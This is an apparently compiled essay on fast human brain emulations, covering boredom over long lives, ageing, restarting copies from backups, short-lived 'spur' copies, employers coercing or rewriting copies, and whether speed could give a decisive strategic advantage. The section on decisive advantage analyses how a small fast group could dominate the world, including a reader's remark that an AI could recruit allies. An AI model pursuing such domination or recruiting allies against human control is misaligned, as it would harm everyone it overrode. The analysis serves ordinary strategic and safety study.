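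Research seems to offer both kinds of pleasure. A mathematician can prove a theorem for the first time only once, but she can enjoy being absorbed in a problem many times. Spacing out the repeatable pleasures may be harder for someone whose employer is running her at great expense to do one thing.

Curiosity may also never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who lives to discover how the universe works, and argues that it is hard to imagine her ever learning everything or growing tired of learning. The podcast Mortality Matters objects that Fischer overestimates how many projects can never be finished. Williams considered a life of intellectual inquiry and thought it unreasonable to suppose that inquiry would stay as fulfilling as it is now if it were all a person could do or imagine doing.

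An upload might have the opposite problem to Elina's. Like an astronomer who has used up the archives, the upload could have plenty of questions but no way to answer them for centuries of subjective time. Pausing would help with that, though it wouldn't help Elina.

In "Immortality without Boredom" (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa object to the fourth step. They distinguish *situational* boredom, which is boredom with a particular thing, from *habitual* boredom, which is boredom with life in general. Repeating an activity can cause situational boredom, but Elina's boredom is habitual. Drawing on psychology, they argue that people don't become habitually bored just because they have satisfied their desires or repeated their experiences. If they are right, what happened to Elina could happen to some people but wouldn't necessarily happen to everyone.

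The Mars-500 results, though limited, fit this view. On average, 55% of the variation in the men's answers came from stable differences between them, so the man who was unhappiest early on tended to be unhappiest later. Basner and colleagues conclude that space agencies need to work out in advance who will cope. A laboratory could choose its uploads the same way, but a person who is content for 17 months may not stay that way for 300 years.

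### Centuries or forever?

A researcher doesn't have to live forever to be useful, but Williams's argument about immortality may still apply to her. Elina gives up after 342 years. IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that the argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an endless one. An upload running at 1,000x would live through 342 years in about four months.

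The argument is much weaker for a life of centuries than for an endless one. If a person can care about only a limited number of things, an endless life is certain to use them up, however many there are. To show that 300 years would be enough, Williams would need to know how many there are and how quickly the person gets through them. Someone with thirty ten-year projects would run out after 300 years, while someone who finds a new interest whenever she finishes an old one would never run out. Elina is a fictional character of Čapek's, so her case isn't evidence of which is more realistic.

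Even if people got bored after a century or two, they could do a lot of work before then. If a researcher running at 1,000x lost interest after 150 subjective years, she would have done nearly four ordinary careers' worth of work in 55 days.

### Minds that age with experience

A researcher can stay motivated and still do worse work as she ages. Ageing affects a living person's mind in at least two ways, because brain tissue decays and habits build up over decades. Engineers could build an emulation without the decay, but it would still accumulate habits, which is why Hanson expects uploads to become too inflexible within a few centuries. Old software has a similar problem, because so many of its parts depend on each other that any change breaks something else.

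Hanson doesn't think the decline starts early. He expects most working uploads to be near their most productive age, which he puts at a subjective 50 or more, depending on the job. Some of his evidence comes from artists. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), psychiatrist Scott Alexander's long discussion of *The Age of Em*, quotes the ages at which artists tend to do their best work, both for "experimental" artists, who work by trial and error, and for "conceptual" artists, who start from a clear idea.

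| | Experimental artists | Conceptual artists |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 46–52 | 24–34 |
| Novelists | 38–50 | 29–40 |
| Directors | 45–63 | 27–43 |

Scientists show a similar split. "Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity" (2011), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg, found that the typical age at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work rose by roughly a decade over the twentieth century. Physicists were unusually young while creating quantum mechanics, when theory mattered most and newcomers had less to learn. The best age therefore seems to depend on the state of the field as well as on the brain.

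Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in "Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact" (2016) that a scientist's most influential paper was about equally likely to be any of the papers she wrote, early or late. Scientists produce their biggest successes young mainly because they publish more then. If this holds for uploads, a researcher who kept up her output could still do her best work late in life.

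These studies apply only loosely to uploads. Older scientists write fewer papers partly because of illness, administrative work and retirement, which an upload could avoid. And no scientist has worked for much longer than sixty years, so the studies can't show whether Hanson's estimate of a few centuries is right.

Running fast might keep a researcher's skills useful for longer. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that uploads would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double, so what they learned when young would still be relevant at the end. A lone chemist at 1,000x would get through a century in five weeks, and chemistry in the outside world would hardly change in that time. If all chemists ran at 1,000x, she would be less lonely, but the field might change as much in each subjective decade as it does in a decade now.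 Her training would then go out of date in the usual way, which could end her career sooner than if she ran alone.

Even old researchers who are still productive can hold a field back. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died in mid-career. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but newcomers published more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A laboratory of brilliant people who never left might lack such newcomers.

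Hanson expects uploads who can no longer compete to retire to a slower speed, which costs very little. Someone running at a thousandth of normal speed would experience about a week every twenty years. But a war or collapse centuries away by the calendar could arrive within a few months of their own time.

### Starting again from a younger copy

A laboratory could save a copy of a researcher at 30, run her until she is 70, and then start again from the saved copy. At 1,000x, 25 of these forty-year careers would fit in one calendar year. None of the 25 women would live to Elina's age. When each one started, her friends living at normal speed would also be at most a year older than she remembered.

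But each woman would start without knowing what the others had learned. The table shows how many of the 1,000 years would be left for new work, depending on how long each woman needs to catch up.

| Time each woman spends catching up | Years left for new work |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 880 |
| 1 year for every earlier career | 700 |
| 2 years for every earlier career | 420 |

In the last case, the 21st woman would need all forty years just to learn what the first twenty had done. Scientists today deal with this by specialising, and the copies could too, but then none of them would understand the whole subject.

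Writing everything down might not be enough. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody succeeded by following published instructions alone, and that everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Those people knew things they hadn't thought to write down, or didn't realise they knew.

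Copies could get around this by meeting. If the lab ran the 70-year-old alongside her 30-year-old self for five subjective years, the overlap would take less than two calendar days. She would be an unusually good teacher, since she would remember exactly what her pupil knew and found confusing. She might also pass on her mistakes. A pupil who had never met her would be more likely to question a theory she had spent thirty years defending.

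The lab could also restart the researcher from a later version, perhaps one saved at 50 instead of 30. She would know more and need less time to catch up, but she would also have twenty more years of habits. The 30-year-old might be better for conceptual work and the 50-year-old for patient experimental work. Nobody could choose with much confidence, since the best age depends on the field and would probably change as the field did.

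### Copies that last a day

Hanson expects much shorter-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An employer would make a spur at the start of the working day and end or retire it when the task was done, often within a subjective hour. The original would not remember the work, and would not age or become less flexible because of it.

Spurs appeal to employers mainly because they never need a night's sleep. Hanson cites research suggesting that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. After an hour's work, a person is therefore about 6% worse and needs a six-minute break. A spur could start fresh, work for an hour and stop. He estimates that spurs cost a half to a third as much as workers who carry on, but spurs lose the chance to learn from their work.

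Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember one day's patients the next. A hospital could give her one good night's sleep, copy her, and use the rested copy over and over. Some research tasks don't require such memories either. A spur could check a calculation, look for bugs in a program, or referee a paper with no memory of having helped to write it.

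A hard problem that takes years is different. Each spur in a chain could pass notes to the next, but if each day's notes took one minute to read, reading them all would fill a twelve-hour working day after 720 days. Even outside research, experience matters more than the surgeon example suggests. When a reader of the blog Econlib asked why anyone would keep an upload running after she had finished a task, Hanson replied that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers.

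### Would the copies agree to work?

All this assumes that a researcher's copies will do the work the laboratory made them for. Hanson thinks most would, because he expects them to see the end of a spur (a short-lived copy) as something they choose not to remember rather than as death. Alexander adds that not everyone has to feel that way. If only a few talented people do, employers can copy them as often as they like, and everyone else will struggle to compete.

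In a 2016 critique on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says Hanson hasn't followed this reasoning far enough. Caplan suggests that employers who could copy anyone would pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson predicts uploads' behaviour from ours throughout the book, but he couldn't do that if uploads were so unlike ordinary people.

Choosing the most obedient people could harm research. A scientist who never objects may also never tell her director that the project rests on a mistake. A laboratory might still want people who can work contentedly for a very long time, but that ability is different from obedience.

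Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't use threats. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that they avoid it because free workers would quit, and he points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. They did build one, but American scientists had already done so. Fear may work less well when nobody knows which idea will succeed and people need to admit quickly that theirs has failed.

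Alexander worries more about employers who change their workers' minds directly. With access to an emulated brain, they could keep a worker permanently on something like a perfected stimulant, or control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. She might then never want to do anything except her task. That would solve the motivation problem, but she would no longer be able to refuse. It might not even produce good research, since people often have useful ideas when their minds wander.

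Ending a copy also raises a moral problem. Hutter predicts that people will value life less once they can make copies cheaply, and says it may then be acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or even kill emulated people if backups exist. But a backup preserves a person only as she was when it was made. If a spur ends after an hour, her original loses about as much as someone who forgets an hour of work. If the lab deletes a researcher at 70 and restarts her from a backup made at 30, forty years of friendships, opinions and memories are lost.

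Consent to ending a copy is also complicated. A researcher might agree in the morning that her copy will end that evening, and the copy will remember agreeing. But the copy is the one who will end, and by evening she may have changed her mind. After forty subjective years, she may have little in common with the young woman who agreed.

A laboratory could avoid much of this by letting its old researchers retire to normal speed. Each would then use about a thousandth of the computing power of a colleague running at 1,000x, so 25 retirees would add only 2.5% to the computing power needed for one fast researcher. They could live among their families again and answer questions from their younger selves, though their replies would seem very slow to a mind running at 1,000x.

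## Would running faster give a decisive advantage over rivals?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Rivals could neither catch up with nor resist anyone who had it. This takes a far larger lead than commercial success does. A company that finishes its research six months before its competitors can make a fortune without coming close to dominating the world.

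Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that someone could have used to conquer the world in the year 1000 but that might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

### From a head start to a lead

Suppose one laboratory has fast uploads for six months before anyone else does. In that time, it makes one year of ordinary progress if its research multiplier is 2, or five years if the multiplier is 10. Its rivals make six months of progress either way. The last column of the table shows how long the rivals, if they then became equally fast, would need to reach the position the leader had reached by the end of the six months.

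| Research multiplier | Progress in six months | Lead over rivals | Time for equally fast rivals to cover the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 5.4 months |
| 100 | 50 years | 49.5 years | 5.9 months |

Rivals who catch up in speed are never more than six months behind in calendar time, however large the multiplier. But six months could be long enough to win a war if the leader has weapons from 50 years in the future.

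The second row has a rough historical parallel. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, and it did not take over the world. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought the United States might have succeeded by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers might not have reached their targets.

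A short head start could grow into a long lead if the multiplier kept rising. Suppose a laboratory's multiplier is 2 in the first month and doubles every month after that, and a rival follows the same path one month later. After six months the leader has made 10.5 years of progress and the rival 5.25, so the one-month head start has become a lead of more than five years. Bostrom has a similar pattern in mind when he argues that a project could win decisively even with another close behind. Uploads fit the pattern less well than AI systems do, because their discoveries don't make them smarter and they need more chips to run faster.

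### How soon could rivals catch up?

A rival that already has uploads can easily match a competitor's speed by adding chips, but making the first upload takes longer. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 specialised microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Scanning it in three months would take about four times the microscopes, parts and workers. Spending more can't shorten the chemical preparation, which takes several weeks.

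A thief could skip all this by copying an existing upload. A two-petabyte copy would take about 18 days to send over a ten-gigabit connection, or would fit on 70 large hard drives. But the upload is a person and might refuse to work for the thief.

The leader also needs other people's cooperation. A fast team might design a new computer chip in a fortnight, then wait three years for a factory to be built to produce it. If a competitor learned of the design in that time and built a factory too, most of the lead would disappear. A fast drug company would still need volunteers for its trials and permission to sell the drug. The lead is easiest to use in work that requires neither factories nor permission, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software.

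Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote part of Grace's post, argues that small groups that invent a technology usually sell or lease it because it is worth more when more people use it. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor would have been unwise to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power. A laboratory with fast uploads could likewise earn a lot by renting them out, but its customers would then share the advantage.

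### Could a small group beat everyone else?

Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion budget, about an eighth of the world economy when he wrote. The AI researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 times are far lower, though they were about research progress rather than total output.

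One reader objected that a group wouldn't need half the world's output if it could control something more specific, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the group smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's property than to let it steal theirs.

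Fast uploads would be easy to find because they would use so much electricity. At a kilowatt each, the 20 million GPUs needed to run one person at 1,000x would use about as much power as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. A government could cut the power or send soldiers. Another reader pointed to Operation Opera, the 1981 air raid in which Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began working.

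Small groups have sometimes won anyway. A few hundred Spaniards under Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire, and a smaller force under Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Incas. Readers of Grace's post debated whether these conquests showed a decisive advantage, since the Spaniards had help from epidemics and many local allies. One reader replied that an AI could recruit allies too.

An upload running at 1,000x speed would have over an hour to think during each sentence she heard. She could keep many conversations going at once, much as a chess master plays 30 opponents by walking from board to board. But her allies would still need days or weeks to decide whether to trust her.

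### Is speed as good as intelligence?

A rival that runs faster is not necessarily smarter. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. At 1,000,000x, those years would pass in less than nine hours, but few people would expect the dog to gain human abilities such as algebra.

The comparison may be unfair to people. Dogs lived much the same way in the year 1000 as they had a thousand years earlier. People have roughly the same brains as their ancestors, but they have built up mathematics, medicine and engineering because they can write down what they learn and teach it to others. An extra thousand years would therefore benefit a person far more than a dog.

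Readers of *Superintelligence 5* discussed a stronger version of this reply. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so perhaps a more intelligent mind is only a faster one. One reader objected that the person must first find the right procedure. A monkey with an unlimited computer would have no idea how to use it to get bananas. Another reader doubted that people could follow a very long procedure accurately. Careful checking can catch many mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who can't think of the procedure.

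Bostrom contrasts speed superintelligence with two other forms. A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds and is especially good at work that can be divided into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

Another reader compared speed and quality using computer programs that find approximate solutions. Making such a program 10% faster speeds up every task equally, while improving the quality of its solutions can suddenly make a practically impossible task easy. A fast upload can plan her rivals' next ten moves before they make one, but a more intelligent rival may have an idea that she would never reach.

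Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. If he is right, a sped-up team's most important project might be to build a smarter machine. That could lead to a decisive advantage, but most of it would come from the machine rather than the team's speed, and a rival might build a similar machine without using uploads.

### One fast mind against many organisations

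A fast team may also compete against large organisations running at normal speed. Grace's argument that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do seems strongest here, because organisations often respond slowly. Her example is someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company has to work out its security procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years. A fast opponent who found a gap in those procedures could use it many times before the managers met.

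Grace's argument is weaker when a problem needs the varied knowledge and approaches that groups bring. At 1,000x speed, a team of like-minded people could spend five weeks, or a century of its own time, on the wrong idea. Only one of its hundreds of separate rival organisations would need to find the right one. The fast team could reduce this risk by uploading people who disagree with each other.

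### When does it pay to react first?

In some contests, the first to act wins everything, even if the margin is tiny. When news makes a share more valuable, the first trader to respond can buy it at the old price. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip for a message by about three milliseconds. The cable reportedly cost $300 million. Within a few years, competitors were sending messages faster by microwave.

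An upload might be bad at this kind of trading. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react, so an upload running at 1,000x would take about 0.2 milliseconds, while trading computers can respond in microseconds. The upload would do better when interpreting the news takes judgement. An analyst who normally takes half an hour to read a company's accounts could read them in under two seconds at 1,000x, though AI programs can also read quickly.

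An upload that already beats its rivals gains nothing from a wider margin. If the second-fastest trader takes a minute to read the accounts, the upload earns no more by finishing in two seconds than in fifty. A reader of Grace's post also doubted that a hedge fund could turn a superhuman trading system into world power. Other traders would soon notice the fund's success, and investigators would suspect insider trading.

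In a negotiation, an upload has time to check every claim and draft a reply while the other side is still speaking. This helps if the other side is poorly prepared or has to answer at once. It helps less if they can take a week to reply.

Speed could even weaken her position. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two people take turns making offers, the more patient one gets the larger share. If $r$ measures how quickly each person loses value from delay, and offers follow each other quickly, then

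$$\text{her share} = \frac{r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{her}} + r_{\text{other}}}$$

Two equally patient people bargaining over a gain split it in half. If one is an upload who is just as impatient per subjective year but runs 1,000 times as fast, the gain loses value to her 1,000 times as fast in calendar time, so her share falls to about 0.1%. She could avoid this by pausing between offers. Her share also wouldn't fall if she measured delay in calendar time, as she might if she were negotiating for a company.

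Extra thinking time could be more valuable in a military emergency. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Advisers running at 1,000x would have three subjective weeks to decide whether a warning was a false alarm, although new radar data would not arrive any faster. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* thought that faster communication would sometimes let people avoid wars, but that it would also become extremely important to identify enemies before they identified you.

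The discussion of Grace's post gives the example of a chess game with one move a year. Reacting first gains nothing in such a game, but a player running at 1,000x would have 1,000 subjective years to choose each move and would gain from thinking longer, as a researcher does when planning an experiment. A farmer running at the same speed could decide what to plant in a few seconds, but her wheat would ripen at the same time as her neighbours'.

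### An economy of faster people

One reader of *Superintelligence 5* worked out what would happen if everyone became ten times faster by imagining that physics slowed down tenfold while people stayed the same. Crops would take ten times as long to grow. Each kilometre of shipping would cost about ten times as much, so people would trade and specialise less. Factories would need ten times as much equipment for the same output, and real wages would fall. The reader also says everything would weigh a tenth as much. Gravity would actually seem 100 times weaker, because a falling object would take ten times as long to cover the same distance, but this mistake doesn't affect the economic argument much.

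Office work would suffer far less. A day would feel 240 hours long, enough for eight cycles of work and sleep, so offices around the world could keep the same hours. Computers would seem about as fast as they were in the mid-2000s. Cars on the motorway would seem to move at 10 kilometres an hour, so people would move closer to work or stay at home. The reader expected growth to rise sharply while businesses reorganised around faster workers, then slow once they had made the easy improvements.

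These changes are all measured in the fast people's own time. A neighbouring country at normal speed would see them produce up to ten times as much software and legal advice each year, but about the same amount of wheat. Both countries could gain from trade. The price of the fast country's services would fall as it sold more of them, and in a war it would still need steel and fuel. An economy of uploads would not need the wheat, but it would need chips and electricity.

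In Hanson's emulation economy, people run at many different speeds. He expects these to cluster around a few standard values so that colleagues can talk to each other, with managers often running faster than the people they supervise. Employers would pay for extra speed only where it was worth the cost. Competitors could buy the same hardware, so a fast worker might be essential to a company without giving it a lasting lead.

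Hanson also responds to the suggestion that a million excellent AI researchers, each running at a million times human speed, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He replies that they would cost at least as much as a trillion people at normal speed, so the emulation economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He adds that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that research progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, 100 times as many researchers would make ten times as much progress. But the rule is about adding researchers, and speeding up each researcher avoids some of the loss that comes from dividing work among more people.

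### What if AI comes first?

Everything so far assumes that the uploads' rivals think at normal speed. The 2026 memo argues that they probably won't. It predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, but human emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s without AGI's help. The memo broadly agrees with Schons's guess of the late 2040s, but predicts that even then the result would be a generic brain that couldn't form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports a later median prediction of 2064 from Anders Sandberg.

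Hanson long expected emulations to come first, because ordinary AI research would have taken centuries at past rates of progress. That prediction is hard to defend now that AI systems can write software and prove new theorems.

AGI would speed up work on emulation, but it would face the same delays in biology as any other fast researcher. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change with experience, partly because each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a person 2 to 4 more. These stages total 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. The memo's summary gives "several years", which seems to leave room for failures.

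The first uploads would also be expensive. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of 20,000 chips, an upload running at five times normal speed would cost $8,000 for each hour's worth of human work, 40 times as much as a senior professional at $200 an hour. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Using all of it for uploads at that speed would provide the working time of 25,000 people, compared with the roughly nine million researchers the world already has.

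The memo's estimates are rough and were made with help from the AI model Claude, and the speed limit is not firm. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for each 0.1-millisecond step takes about 11 microseconds, slightly too long to run at 10x. More chips could shorten that time but would cost more. The memo also assumes that all the chips must wait for each other after every step, which would rule out speeds above 100x. A program like Feng and colleagues', which uses the natural delay of nerve signals to deliver messages, could relax that limit.

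The larger problem, which speed would not solve, is that AI systems would also be fast and would cost much less. An upload running at five times human speed might be faster than her former colleagues but slower than the AI systems they were using. The memo estimates that the chips for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and it concludes that uploads are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

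People might still want uploads when they needed a particular person's judgement, or when they trusted a human more than a machine. But according to the memo, an upload probably wouldn't be easier to trust. Scanning destroys the original brain, and small errors in how the model learns could change the person's character, much as long-term drug use can. A government might then have a very fast adviser whose character differed from that of the person it chose.

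According to the memo, uploads could matter much more in one situation, in which governments would have to agree to stop developing AI and keep to the agreement long enough for someone to build emulations. The memo's estimate of the chance of such an agreement, in a world where uploads would also be useful, is about 1%.
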